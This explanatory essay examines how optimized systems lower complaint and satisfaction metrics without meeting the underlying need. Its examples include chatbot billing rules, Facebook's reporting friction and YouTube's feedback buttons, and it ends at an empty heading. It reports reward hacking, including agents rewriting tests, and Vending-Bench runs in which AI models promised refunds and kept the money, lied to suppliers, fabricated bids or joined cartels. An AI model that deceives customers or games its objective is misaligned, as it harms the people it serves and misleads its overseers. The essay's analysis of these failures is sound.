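# Meeting a need versus eliminating it: a recurring failure of optimized systems

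## Serving a need and making it disappear: the basic distinction

Companies, public agencies and AI developers often manage a service using a proxy for how well people are doing, such as the number of complaints, the number of open requests or the average rating after a chat. The proxy improves when people get what they needed, but it improves just as much when they give up asking, go elsewhere or come to believe they never wanted it. A system under strong pressure to improve the proxy can therefore remove the signs of a need without meeting it.

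A customer pays $60 for an electric kettle that does not heat. She asks the shop for a refund, and the shop's software opens a request, which can close in four ways. The shop may pay her. She may give up after three calls to a phone menu that has no option for refunds, and the request lapses. The shop may send her to the manufacturer's repair department, which does not give refunds, and mark the request as transferred. Or an agent may persuade her, wrongly, that her tap water caused the fault and that she has no claim, so she withdraws the request. In all four cases the number of open requests falls by one, so a manager who watches that number cannot tell from it which one happened.

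| How the request ends | Change in open requests | Does she have her money? | Does she still want it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop pays | −1 | Yes | No, she has it |
| She gives up in the menu | −1 | No | Yes |
| The shop sends her to the repair department | −1 | No | Yes |
| An agent talks her out of it | −1 | No | No |

Real firms come close to the middle two rows. Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, argue that many service organizations work in tiers. First-level agents have little authority to pay out, so a customer who wants more must go through the extra hassle of taking the claim to a manager. A plain-language account of the work, *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), describes a call center whose agents could offer a replacement or look up an order, but told anyone who insisted on a refund to call the US headquarters during office hours.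 Some callers do not bother, which saves the company the payout.

It is harder to say how often complaints go this way. According to ASU News' *Customer service is worse than ever and so is consumers' rage* (2020), about 35% of the complainants in one survey wanted their money back and 14% got it, while 58% felt that complaining had led to nothing. But complaining often works. In Customer Care Measurement & Consulting's *2025 National Customer Rage Study* (2025), 40% of complainants were delighted or completely satisfied, a share that had risen steadily, though 68% described complaining as effortful. A count of closed complaints would not distinguish the satisfied complainants from the dissatisfied ones.

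### Needs, wants and indicators

A *need* is something a person requires for a purpose or for their wellbeing, whether or not they ask for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes two senses of the word. An instrumental need serves a purpose, which could be almost anything, as when Mary needs a hat to avoid sunburn. A categorical need is something a person is harmed by going without, such as food or water. The kettle customer needs her $60 in the instrumental sense, while someone having a stroke needs treatment in the categorical sense.

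People can have a need without feeling it. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's survey reports of their own illnesses with diagnostic tests on the same people. The self-reports substantially understated hypertension and lung disease, although the researchers accept that self-reports are a reasonable guide to overall health. McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, argues philosophically against the common view that we know our needs by feeling them, as we know some of our desires.

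A *want* is what a person desires at a given time. It can change while the need stays the same. For example, a child who refuses vegetables on Monday and eats them on Tuesday needs them on both days.

The line between needs and wants is less firm than that example suggests. People once thought of refrigeration and internet access as preferences and now widely call them needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such changes invite the suspicion that a need is only a want that society has come to expect will be satisfied. The distinction also risks paternalism, since whoever decides what other people "really" need can overrule them. The encyclopedia cites the philosopher James Griffin's example of scholars who would rather have a bigger library than exercise equipment. The equipment meets a need and the library only a desire, yet it would be odd to insist on the equipment. The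 distinction works well for a broken kettle or an untreated illness, where hardly anyone disputes what the person lacks, but it becomes less reliable the less a case resembles those.

An *indicator* is something observable that a system counts as a sign of need, such as a complaint, a request, an insurance claim or a rating. Indicators can badly misrepresent who needs what. The economist Amartya Sen gave an example from public health: if health were measured by self-reported illness, the United States would rank below the Indian state of Kerala, and the state of Bihar, where provision is poor, would rank highest of the three.

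### Four ways to bring an indicator down

*Serving* ends the indicator by giving the person what they needed. Residents report a pothole, a crew fills it, and the reports stop.

*Suppressing* makes it harder or pointless to speak up, so the indicator disappears while the need and the want remain. For example, a tenant without heating stops writing to the landlord after a neighbor who complained loses her lease.

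*Redirecting* ends it by sending the person elsewhere, or by giving them a substitute that does not meet the need. For example, a school with no speech therapist shortens its waiting list by referring a child who stammers to a reading club.

*Dissolving* a need ends it by changing what the person wants or believes, so that they no longer ask. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries raises satisfaction more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So the assistant soothes her and supports her old habits, and Alice ends up truly satisfied, though nothing in the example suggests that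 her health has improved.

Only serving meets the need. *Eliminating a need* is the umbrella term for suppressing, redirecting and dissolving when they leave the need unserved. The term is slightly ironic because the need remains in every case, though the person may no longer want what they asked for. The silenced tenant still wants heating and would probably say so to someone she trusted. The child's parents still want a therapist, at least until they mistake the reading club for one. Alice no longer wants what she asked for and would say in a survey that she was content.

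Whether a need is served or made to disappear does not depend on the channel. If the repair department had paid for the kettle, the transfer would have served the customer. An agent also helps her by showing her that the kettle works once she presses the switch on its base, even though this ends her want.

Isaiah Berlin defined liberty as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling a person's desires, but later saw a flaw in this definition. If freedom depended on satisfied desires, he wrote in a passage that Mises Daily quotes, "I could increase freedom as effectively by eliminating desires as by satisfying them". Any score that rises as the number of unsatisfied desires falls has the same flaw.

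### Objectives, proxies and how AI systems learn from people

An *objective* is the quantity that people train, pay or manage a system to increase or reduce. For a machine-learning model, it is a formula, and training gradually adjusts the model to score better on it. For a contractor, it may be a clause about fees, and for a call-center team, a weekly target. The people in charge usually care about something too vague or too expensive to measure, so they use a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure and tends to rise and fall with what they care about.

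Goodhart's law is the observation that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens in AI training. Early on, a high score on the proxy measure goes with real quality. Further optimization pushes the model toward unusual outputs that the scoring system has rarely processed, and superficial marks of quality can then be enough to earn a high score. The result is *reward hacking*, in which the model raises its proxy score while bypassing or damaging what its designers wanted.

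Wang and colleagues trace the weakness to compression. A single score stands for many things, so very different behaviors, such as giving a valid proof and fabricating an argument, get the same score, and training drifts toward whichever is easiest to produce. The refund count is a very crude compression because it gives the same score to four endings, only one of which costs the shop $60.

The gap between proxy and goal can become very wide. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment with legal-reasoning models, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 scorings while the true reward stayed near zero. More optimization can also do harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) relates the outcome to the mismatch between proxy and goal, particularly how common extreme mismatches are. As they become more common, further optimization first stops helping, then makes results on the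 goal worse as the proxy improves.

A *recommender system* is one kind of AI system that learns from signals people give off. It chooses which posts, videos or products to show each person, usually by predicting what that person will respond to. Some recommenders use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring reward. Carroll and colleagues note that these recommenders generally treat engagement, such as a click, as the reward at each step and try to maximize the total over time.

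The other kind is the chatbot trained by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a single score that predicts those choices. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. In symbols, training maximizes the average of r − βD, where r is the reward model's score, D measures the drift and β sets the strength of the penalty.

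The chatbot thus learns to maximize a model of human judgment, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) distinguishes from the judgment itself. The paper describes a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which the proxy score kept rising while the "true" score peaked and then fell. The "true" score came from another fixed reward model standing in for people, so the experiment simulated the effect rather than measuring it in a deployed chatbot.

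### When the score depends on the person

In many cases of reward hacking, the people whom the system serves play no part. The proxy in *Better Call Reward* scored surface features of the model's text, so it could rise without changing any reader's mind. A refund count, by contrast, depends on whether customers ask for refunds. Clicks, reports and insurance claims are also acts of the people served, and satisfaction is a state they are in. A system with this kind of objective can raise its score by improving the thing a person needs or by influencing the person directly.

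The closest parallel in the AI literature is probably tampering with the means of measurement. Wang and colleagues list, among the ways coding agents cheat, rewriting a test instead of fixing the faulty code. A customer who gives up in a phone menu is like the rewritten test in that the problem no longer registers but remains unsolved. The difference is that the customer is also the one who needed it solved.

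This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a designer tries ten versions of the menu and keeps the one that leaves the fewest requests open. If that version closes requests by exhausting people, the designer may never find out. Some objectives actively reward changing the person, a property known as an influence incentive, while others only allow it.

### Why a low count proves so little

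Serving a need also makes it disappear, which makes such systems hard to judge. A help desk may have no open requests because it resolves them well or because people can't reach it, so the number of open requests isn't enough to judge it without knowing the cause.

The difficulty also arises in official unemployment figures, where no machine is involved. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) generally counts a person without a job as unemployed only if they are available for work and have actively looked for it in the past four weeks. By this definition, about 7.1 million Americans were unemployed in October 2026. Another 6.0 million wanted a job but were not counted, including 448,000 "discouraged workers", who believed there were no jobs for them.

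In November the unemployment rate fell from 4.1% to 4.0%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month and that the labor force shrank by about 178,000 people. Carl Weinberg, an economist at the research firm High Frequency Economics, called the figures "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who want to work already have jobs. Elise Gould, in *A weakening labor market*, wrote that the rate had fallen for the "wrong" reasons, as workers left the labor force. The rate alone cannot settle which of them is right. The Bureau provides more evidence by also asking people outside the count whether they want a job, but a shop that tracks only open requests has no equivalent question.

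Choosing between readings like these requires a *baseline*: what the person would have wanted, done or received had the system not acted. For the customer whom the agent persuaded to withdraw her request, the baseline is that she still believes, correctly, that her kettle is faulty and that the shop should pay. Nobody observes this baseline, since the shop's records contain only her withdrawal, and a count of open requests doesn't distinguish her from the customer who got her $60.

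## Customer-service bots paid when the customer stops asking

Companies usually judge a customer-service bot by its *deflection rate* or its *resolution rate*. The deflection rate is the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a human employee. A customer who gives up in frustration raises it as much as one who learns how to reset her password. The resolution rate is the share of contacts in which the bot solves the problem by itself. It should exclude customers who gave up, but the software has to infer from the chat whether the problem was solved, and often the only evidence is that the customer stopped replying.

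Some vendors now charge per resolution, so this inference also determines the bill. There is a good case for charging this way. A vendor paid per message would earn most from long, useless conversations, and one paid a flat fee would earn the same whether or not the bot worked. A fee per solved problem gives the vendor a reason to solve problems, provided the count of solved problems is roughly right.

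### What Intercom charges for

Intercom, a company that makes customer-service software, sells businesses an AI agent called Fin. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the company's help page on billing, Intercom charges the business $0.99 for each resolution, at most once per conversation. A resolution is "confirmed" if the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks", and "assumed" if the customer leaves after that answer without asking for more help.

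Intercom can hardly avoid assuming that some customers who leave without replying got the help they needed. Someone who asks a bot for a shop's opening hours will often read the answer and close the tab, so if Intercom charged only when customers said thank you, it would go unpaid for many successful answers. But people also leave because the answer was useless. Intercom's rules explicitly cover several of these cases.

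| What happens | Does Intercom charge? |
|---|---|
| The customer thanks Fin for its answer | Yes |
| She leaves after an answer, satisfied or not | Yes |
| She asks for a person, then goes quiet while Fin collects details | Yes |
| An employee steps in after Fin's answer, before she has asked for more help | Yes |
| She leaves after Fin asks a clarifying question | No |
| Fin detects frustration and hands her to a person | No |
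| She returns to the same conversation for more help | No, Intercom deducts the charge |

The second row includes frustrated customers. According to Intercom's page, a business pays when a customer is frustrated with Fin's answer "and just leaves".

The third row is harder to defend. Intercom offers a setting under which Fin collects information from a customer who has asked for a person. If she then goes quiet, the conversation still counts as resolved and the business pays. She has already said that the answer was not enough, so her silence is poor evidence that her problem was resolved. The rule is also hard to reconcile with a promise on the same page that a business pays nothing if a customer explicitly asks for a human "at any point".

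If a customer doesn't reply to a clarifying question from Fin, the business pays nothing, because Fin has not yet given an answer. This protects buyers, but it can also make guessing more profitable for Intercom than asking. Suppose a customer writes only "my order is wrong". Fin could ask which item she means, or it could guess and paste in the returns policy. If Fin asks, suppose one customer in five leaves, and one in ten of those who stay later asks for a person. Asking then earns Intercom $0.99 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 71 cents per conversation. If Fin guesses, suppose one customer in four asks for a person and the rest leave quietly, some with their problem solved and some without. Guessing then earns $0.99 × 0.75, or about 74 cents. These numbers are invented, and Intercom may well train Fin to ask whenever a message is unclear. But if it tuned Fin only on revenue, with customers like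 these, Fin would learn to guess.

### The safeguards, and whom they miss

The deduction for returning customers applies even if the customer comes back in a later billing period, so a business does not pay for an answer that turns out not to work a month later. But she has to come back to the same conversation. If she phones instead, or gives up, the business still pays.

By default, Fin hands over a customer who shows frustration or asks for a human, and Intercom charges nothing for that handover. Intercom also advises businesses on its help page to add their own escalation rules so that fewer frustrated customers are counted as assumed resolutions. These rules depend on the customer typing something that reveals her mood. If she writes "this is useless", she will probably get a person, but if she closes the tab without complaining, the conversation counts as resolved. Fin can send a follow-up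 message after four minutes of silence, but that message doesn't affect whether the conversation counts as resolved.

Two other features weaken Intercom's incentive to keep customers with the bot. A business can write a procedure for Fin that ends in a handover to an employee, and Intercom charges $0.99 when Fin completes it, so Intercom loses nothing by passing those customers on. Businesses can also look up every conversation they paid for. A manager who doubts the count can read fifty assumed resolutions and see how many look solved, although when a customer stopped replying, the transcript won't always show whether the problem was solved.

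One buyer did go through the charges. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (2025), a thread on Intercom's community forum, a user called bosbeest described the problem at a company that makes photo equipment for theme parks and museums. When the equipment fails, its operators have visitors queuing and need help quickly. Support staff stepped in as soon as they saw Fin give a wrong answer, but the company found that it was still charged for these conversations as Fin resolutions. To avoid the charge, staff would have had to let a stressed customer work through useless instructions until she asked for a human. During a server outage, the company paid about a dollar for each customer it told that a fix was on the way.

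According to bosbeest, Intercom made the rule because it worried that businesses would avoid the fee by stepping in whenever Fin had answered correctly, before the customer could confirm the answer. Businesses could cheat this way, but another user suggested allowing free interventions and investigating only the accounts with an unusually high rate of them, which would deal with cheating without charging everybody else. An Intercom support engineer first explained the rule and recommended better documentation. A colleague later agreed that stepping in "should be seen as good judgment, not something to be penalized" and passed the thread on internally. The help page still has the charge, with an exception for conversations in which Fin has told the customer that it has no answer.

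Other users in the thread had gotten better results by improving the information Fin could use. One reported that confirmed resolutions rose from 15% to almost 30% after the business let Fin learn from its past conversations. A business can therefore use Fin well under this pricing, but a badly run Fin can also produce a respectable resolution rate.

### A rival's definition

Zendesk, a competitor, adds a check that Intercom's billing rules lack. It counts a request as an automated resolution only after 72 hours of inactivity, and only if an AI evaluation confirms that the bot's response was relevant. Zendesk uses these resolutions to calculate what its customers pay, and describes them as requests its AI agent resolved without escalation to a human. According to an employee's post in Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, the sequence is similar for email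 and web forms: the bot replies from the company's knowledge base, 72 hours pass without a public reply from a human agent, and the AI evaluation runs on the conversation.

The evaluation should catch a bot that answers a question about a broken printer with the shipping policy. Under Fin's rules, that reply could count as a resolution if the customer left the conversation. But instructions for restarting the printer are relevant even if they don't work, and the evaluator sees only the conversation.

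According to *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, Zendesk also counts a conversation as unresolved if the customer starts a live chat, submits a contact form, requests a callback or tells the bot that she still needs help, or if the bot did not understand the request. A callback request rules out a resolution even if the customer then goes quiet, which seems a better rule than Intercom's. But all of these conditions except the last require the customer to do something. If she does nothing, the evaluator decides whether the conversation was resolved.

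SparrowDesk (2026), a smaller vendor, also divides resolutions into confirmed and assumed. It counts a thank-you as confirmation only if the customer and the bot exchange no more messages for 24 hours. This wait is useful because people often thank a bot before trying its advice.

### A month of conversations

Suppose a business has 1,000 Fin conversations in a month. In 300, customers confirm that the answer helped. In 400, they leave without replying to Fin's answer, and a quarter of them still have their problem. In the other 300, Fin hands them to a person under its default rules, at no charge.

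| How the conversation ended | Conversations | Charge | Solved by Fin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer confirmed | 300 | $297 | 300 |
| Customer left silently | 400 | $396 | 300 |
| Fin handed over | 300 | $0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | $693 | 600 |

The business pays $693 and sees a resolution rate of 70%, but the true rate is 60%. It has spent $99 on conversations that solved nothing, and each solved problem has cost about $1.16 instead of the advertised $0.99.

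The quarter is a guess. If *u* is the share of silent customers whose problem remains, the true rate is 70% − 40% × *u*. It could be anywhere from 30%, if every silent customer still has the problem, to 70%, if none do, and the reported rate would be 70% in every case. To narrow the range, a business has to estimate *u* from something other than the bill, such as a follow-up survey.

Deductions narrow the gap. If 30 of the 100 unserved customers return to the same conversation and reach a person, the bill falls to $663.30 and the reported rate to 67%, but the other 70 are still counted as successes.

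Suppose Intercom changes Fin so that 100 fewer conversations end in a handover. It earns another $99 whether it does this by solving those customers' problems or by making it a little harder to reach a person, so that 100 customers give up after an answer. In both cases the reported resolution rate rises from 70% to 80%. The true rate rises from 60% to 70% in the first case and stays at 60% in the second.

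Whether the business would object to the second change depends on what it wants from the bot. It could complain that it was paying for nothing. But it would also save its employees' time, and if that time costs more than $0.99 per conversation, 100 customers who give up are cheaper than 100 who reach an employee. Dukes and Zhu's argument about human call centers also applies here, since hassle that deters a claim saves the company the payout too. The vendor and the business can both gain while the customer, who isn't party to their contract, gets nothing. Many businesses care about keeping their customers, though, and they will see this differently.

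### What customers say about the bots

Surveys give some idea of what customers do after a bad experience, though they cannot supply *u* for any particular company. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March. It found that 27% said they would give a chatbot a second chance after one had let them down, and 87% said that access to a human agent is essential when companies use generative AI in customer service.

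The 27% bears on the deduction for returning customers, which works only if an unhappy customer comes back to the chat. Most respondents say they would stay away. The figure can't be used directly in the ledger, because going back to an old conversation to demand a person is not quite the same as giving a chatbot another try. Stated intentions are also a weak guide to behavior. In the same survey, 49% said they would have been open to using a company chatbot had one been available, but only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their most recent service interaction.

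In an earlier release from the same survey, Gartner (2026) reported that customers were about three times as likely to use an outside generative AI tool as the company's own chatbot. Use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots had not changed measurably since 2022. So a customer who leaves Fin without an answer may get one from a general-purpose chatbot. If she does, the outcome is less bad than it appears from the ledger, but the business still pays Intercom $0.99 for an answer Fin did not provide.

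*People 'Hate' AI Customer Service Chatbots*, an Entrepreneur article (Small, 2026), reports a second survey, in which the survey company Qualtrics found that nearly one in five consumers who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, four times the rate for AI use in general. Small gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the question, so the comparison calls for some caution. Taken at face value, the result also means that more than four in five saw some benefit, which is more favorable to the bots than the headline suggests. Small blames the companies more than the technology, arguing that those that measure success by deflecting customers end up trapping them in loops.

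Gartner analyst Eric Keller gives companies similar advice: a bot should connect customers to human support, not serve as a "containment trap". His argument is partly commercial. In a separate Gartner survey of 1,303 senior leaders, conducted from January through April 2026, only 24% of service and support leaders could show positive financial returns across their uses of AI. Keller attributes the disappointing results of customer-facing AI more to a mismatch with what customers expect than to limits in the technology. Gartner sells advice to these leaders, but if Keller is right, a company that drives customers away from the chat may not even be saving money.

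### A promised refund in a simulated shop

Keller also argues that customers increasingly expect AI to do tasks for them, such as booking an appointment or updating an account. Of the surveyed customers who use generative AI, 58% had used it to complete a task. A bot that can act for a company may also get to decide who receives a refund. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, has shown how that can go wrong in a simulation called Vending-Bench.

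The AI model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and answers email. In the current version, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, customers sometimes demand refunds, and the model is scored only on its money balance at the end of the year. Its instructions are to "do whatever it takes" to maximize that balance.

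Manthorpe reported for Sky News in *Claude Opus 4.6* (February 2026) that Anthropic's model of that name had earned $8,017 over a year, well ahead of its competitors. During that year, a customer bought an out-of-date Snickers bar and asked for her money back, which was $3.50 according to the business magazine Inc. The model agreed, but then reasoned that it "could skip the refund entirely, since every dollar matters", and didn't pay her. In its review of the year, the model credited "refund avoidance" with saving hundreds of dollars.

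The customer stopped complaining because she believed her money was on its way. Her case is closest to the one in the kettle example where the agent talks the customer out of her claim. Both customers stop asking because they believe something false, though this one will find out when no refund arrives.

People disagree about how much the episode reveals about real shops. The researchers thought the model had probably worked out that it was in a simulation, where no real person would go without $3.50, and its instructions could be read as permission to use unfair tactics. Critics reply that an honest agent would not lie to customers even in a game, unless the rules made clear that lying was part of it. Later runs support the critics on one point, since they show that the instructions do not force a model to cheat its customers and that cheating is not necessary to win. Andon Labs gave the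 same instructions to Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. Opus 4.7 paid none of them, while GPT-5.5 paid them all and still made more money than Opus 4.7 in the version of the test where models compete with each other.

Anthropic's later models have not improved steadily. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no sign of the earlier deceptive behavior, though the model earned less. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Claude Fable 5 a step back toward the earlier models. Claude Opus 5 then set a record with an average balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). The article cautions that a simulation does not prove the model would behave the same way in a live business.

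The September results in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) were mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to join price cartels, which Opus 5 had proposed or joined in all six of its competitive games, but it still lied to suppliers and refused customers refunds. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's xAI, refused most refunds. GPT-6 Sol became the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. GPT-6 Astra earned the most, averaging $15,515, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied.

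Refusing a refund is at least more honest than promising one and keeping the money. A customer who is refused knows she won't get the money, and she can complain again or warn other people. Vending-Bench scores only the final balance, so a model saves the same $3.50 either way. Real help desks often count open complaints too, and there the broken promise would score better than the refusal, at least until the customer asked where her money was.

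## Report buttons and feedback controls on social platforms

Social platforms take complaints mainly through two kinds of control. A report button lets users flag a post that may break the platform's rules or the law, such as a threat or a scam. A "not interested" button lets them request fewer recommendations of content that may be legal and that other people enjoy.

User reports form a queue that reviewers or software have to work through, which costs money. When a user reports a post and a reviewer removes it, the post also becomes training data for software that finds similar posts. A "not interested" click likewise teaches the recommender what to show less. Reports also affect some of the figures that platforms publish about how safe they are.

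A longer reporting form shortens the queue of reports because some people give up partway. It can also improve the platform's published figures, even though the posts those people wanted to report stay up. But it worsens the moderation software's training data, which then includes fewer examples of what the software missed, so a platform that wants good software has some reason to keep reporting easy.

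Facebook's *proactive rate* for hate speech is the share of removed posts that the company's own systems found before any user reported them. Rosen (2021), then the company's vice president of integrity, wrote in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that this rate had risen from 23.6% to over 97%.

The proactive rate is *A* / (*A* + *R*), where *A* is the number of posts that software finds and *R* is the number of others removed because of user reports. Suppose software finds 800 hateful posts in a week and reports lead to the removal of another 200. The rate is 80%. If Facebook adds steps to the reporting form and users give up on reporting half of those 200 posts, the rate rises to 800/900, or 89%, even though the software is no better and 100 more hateful posts stay up.

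### Facebook's hate-speech complaints

In October 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported a similar case at Facebook, based on internal documents. According to the documents, in 2019 Facebook cut the time that human reviewers spent on users' hate-speech complaints and made other changes that lowered the number of complaints. The Journal wrote that this made the company's AI look more successful in its public statistics than it was. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* reprints part of the article.

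Slashdot's *New Internal Documents Contradict Facebook's Claims that AI Can Enforce Its Rules* (2021) quotes a passage on how Facebook sharply reduced user complaints by adding "friction", meaning extra steps, to the reporting process. Cost was a motive, as Facebook was spending $104 million a year on reviewing suspected hate speech and a manager proposed "hate speech cost controls". Facebook told the Wall Street Journal that it had put the savings into better algorithms and had since removed some of the friction.

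The documents also include a senior engineer's estimate from mid-2019 that Facebook's automated systems removed posts that generated 2% of the views of hate speech on the platform. In March 2021 another team estimated 3% to 5%. These estimates are compatible with a proactive rate of 97% because that rate counts only the posts that were removed. Suppose a platform has 1,000 hateful posts. Its software finds and removes 39, and reviewers remove one more after a report. The proactive rate is 39/40, or 97.5%, and 960 hateful posts remain.

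Rosen wrote the post in response to reporting on the leaked documents. He accepted that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and argued that people should judge Facebook by *prevalence*, the share of content views that are of hate speech. Prevalence was about 0.05%, or 5 views in every 10,000, and had fallen by almost half over the previous three quarters. Rosen also objected to counting only removals. When software can't classify a post with enough confidence, Facebook may show the post to fewer people instead of deleting it, because a lower threshold for deletion would also remove posts by people describing or condemning the hate they have experienced.

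Prevalence is a much better measure for this purpose. Facebook estimates it from a sample of what people see, so a longer reporting form can't lower it, and might raise it by leaving more hateful posts up. But prevalence is an average over the whole platform, so a post with 40 views hardly affects it, even if someone's neighbors are using that post to threaten her and she needs it taken down. An average can also hide places where reporting barely works. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) found that Facebook had not translated its hate-speech pages into Dari or Pashto, Afghanistan's two main languages.

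Rosen's post does not mention the changes to the reporting form. A sharp fall in complaints also does not prove suppression, since many of the missing complaints may have been mistaken.

### The European Commission's case against Meta

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give people a simple way to report illegal content and to challenge moderation decisions. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta's Facebook and Instagram fell short of both requirements.

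According to a news report on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site, the Commission said that Meta had put unnecessary steps into its reporting process and appeared to use deceptive design that could be "confusing and dissuading", so its tools for flagging and removing illegal content might be ineffective. Meta denied any breach and, according to Particle.news' *EU Alleges Meta and TikTok Breached the Digital Services Act*, said it had already updated its reporting options and appeals to comply with the law.

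The European Commission settled this part of the case on November 30, 2026, when it made promises from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta therefore avoided a possible fine, and the Commission's finding on the reporting tools remains preliminary.

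The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users will reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks, down from 11 to 20. The form will fill in a signed-in user's name and the post's address. Users will pick a category such as fraud instead of writing a legal explanation. People who appeal a moderation decision will get a text box to explain why.

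Even small losses at each step add up over 20 clicks. If a hypothetical 5% of people gave up at every click, 90% would finish a two-click form, 57% an 11-click form and 36% a 20-click form. Real losses surely vary more from click to click, since a demand for a legal explanation will put off more people than a button marked "next".

Meta also agreed to remove what the Commission called "emotionally manipulative language", including prompts that urged users to consult a lawyer before reporting illegal content. Such a prompt may convince a user that the post is probably legal and that she has nothing to report. If she is wrong, the prompt has ended her complaint by changing her mind, whereas a user who gives up at the fifteenth click still wants the post removed.

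Three days after the settlement, the European Commission issued a new preliminary finding against Meta, this time about scam advertisements. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of deceptive ads had generated billions of impressions in the EU, and Meta had not given users adequate tools to report the ones they recognized. Meta can still contest the finding. Its incentives are also different here, because a justified report about an ad can reduce the company's revenue as well as take time to review.

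### A placebo button on YouTube

A complaint can also go through easily and change very little. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published the best-known test of this, *Does This Button Work?*, in September 2022. Volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on YouTube videos. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to a group. Depending on the group, the button sent YouTube a "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel", a request to remove the video from the volunteer's watch history, or, for the placebo group, nothing.

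Mozilla's *Quantitative study* analyzed data from 22,722 participants between December 2021 and June 2022. Of these, 6,147 rejected a total of 30,314 videos. Research assistants compared rejected videos with later recommendations and marked a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to a video that participant had rejected. The table combines the rates that Tubefilter (2022) reported with the reductions in Engadget's *YouTube's ‘dislike’ barely works, according to new study on recommendations*.

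| What the button sent | Bad recommendations | Share prevented, compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (placebo) | 39% | – |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |

The percentages in the middle column are shares of the video pairs that the assistants judged, although Tubefilter describes them as shares of participants. The researchers deliberately chose many of those pairs to include likely matches. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates that only about 2.3% of all recommendations to the placebo group were bad. The comparison between groups still holds.

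The placebo matters because bad recommendations became rarer over time in every group, including the placebo group. A person who clicked "not interested" and saw fewer unwanted videos a month later could easily have credited the button.

YouTube rejected the study. According to *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*, the company said the method did not account for how its controls work. The objection has some merit, because "Not interested" appears on a single video, and a viewer who is tired of one football clip may still want football. Mozilla's researchers conceded that one click should perhaps not suppress a whole topic. But "don't recommend channel" is a clear instruction, and it did not always work. In the placebo group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. Among people whose button sent the instruction, the figure was about 0.1%.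 Some of them may have gone back to the channel on their own, though Mozilla doubts this explains every case.

### Later tests

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports a very different result for the same button. Simulated users each watched 40 videos on a political or antireligious topic, then repeatedly used a single method to try to get rid of the topic. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average. No method had much effect on the recommendations shown beside a playing video.

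Liu and colleagues point out that Mozilla could not control what its volunteers did after rejecting a video, and some may have gone on to watch similar ones. The simulated users never did. They repeatedly reloaded the homepage and clicked "not interested" on the first video from the unwanted topic. The two studies may both be right, since the button may work for someone who uses it persistently and never watches anything similar, but do little for someone who clicks once and carries on as usual. Mozilla's figure is probably the better guide to what most viewers experienced in 2022.

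In a survey of 300 American adults by Liu and colleagues, 44% did not know the button existed. Those who knew about it rated it below "don't recommend channel", which agrees with Mozilla's ranking and contradicts the simulation.

In the newest test, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained TikTok accounts to receive videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied each account's history so they could compare different behaviors from the same starting point. Some accounts skipped every video on the topic, while others marged those videos "Not Interested". Both methods reduced how often the topic appeared, and the button usually worked better. But TikTok puts the button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press, where people may not look for it.

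In the last phase, some of the TikTok accounts stopped objecting and watched the topic again. Many soon had feeds full of it, more often with cooking and fitness than with betting. People who watch cooking videos to the end probably want cooking videos. But when someone who rejected fitness videos because they made her hate her body lingers over one late at night, her earlier click is better evidence of what she needs than her viewing time. A recommender that gives more weight to the latest behavior will still go by the viewing time.

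### Filtering or suppressing?

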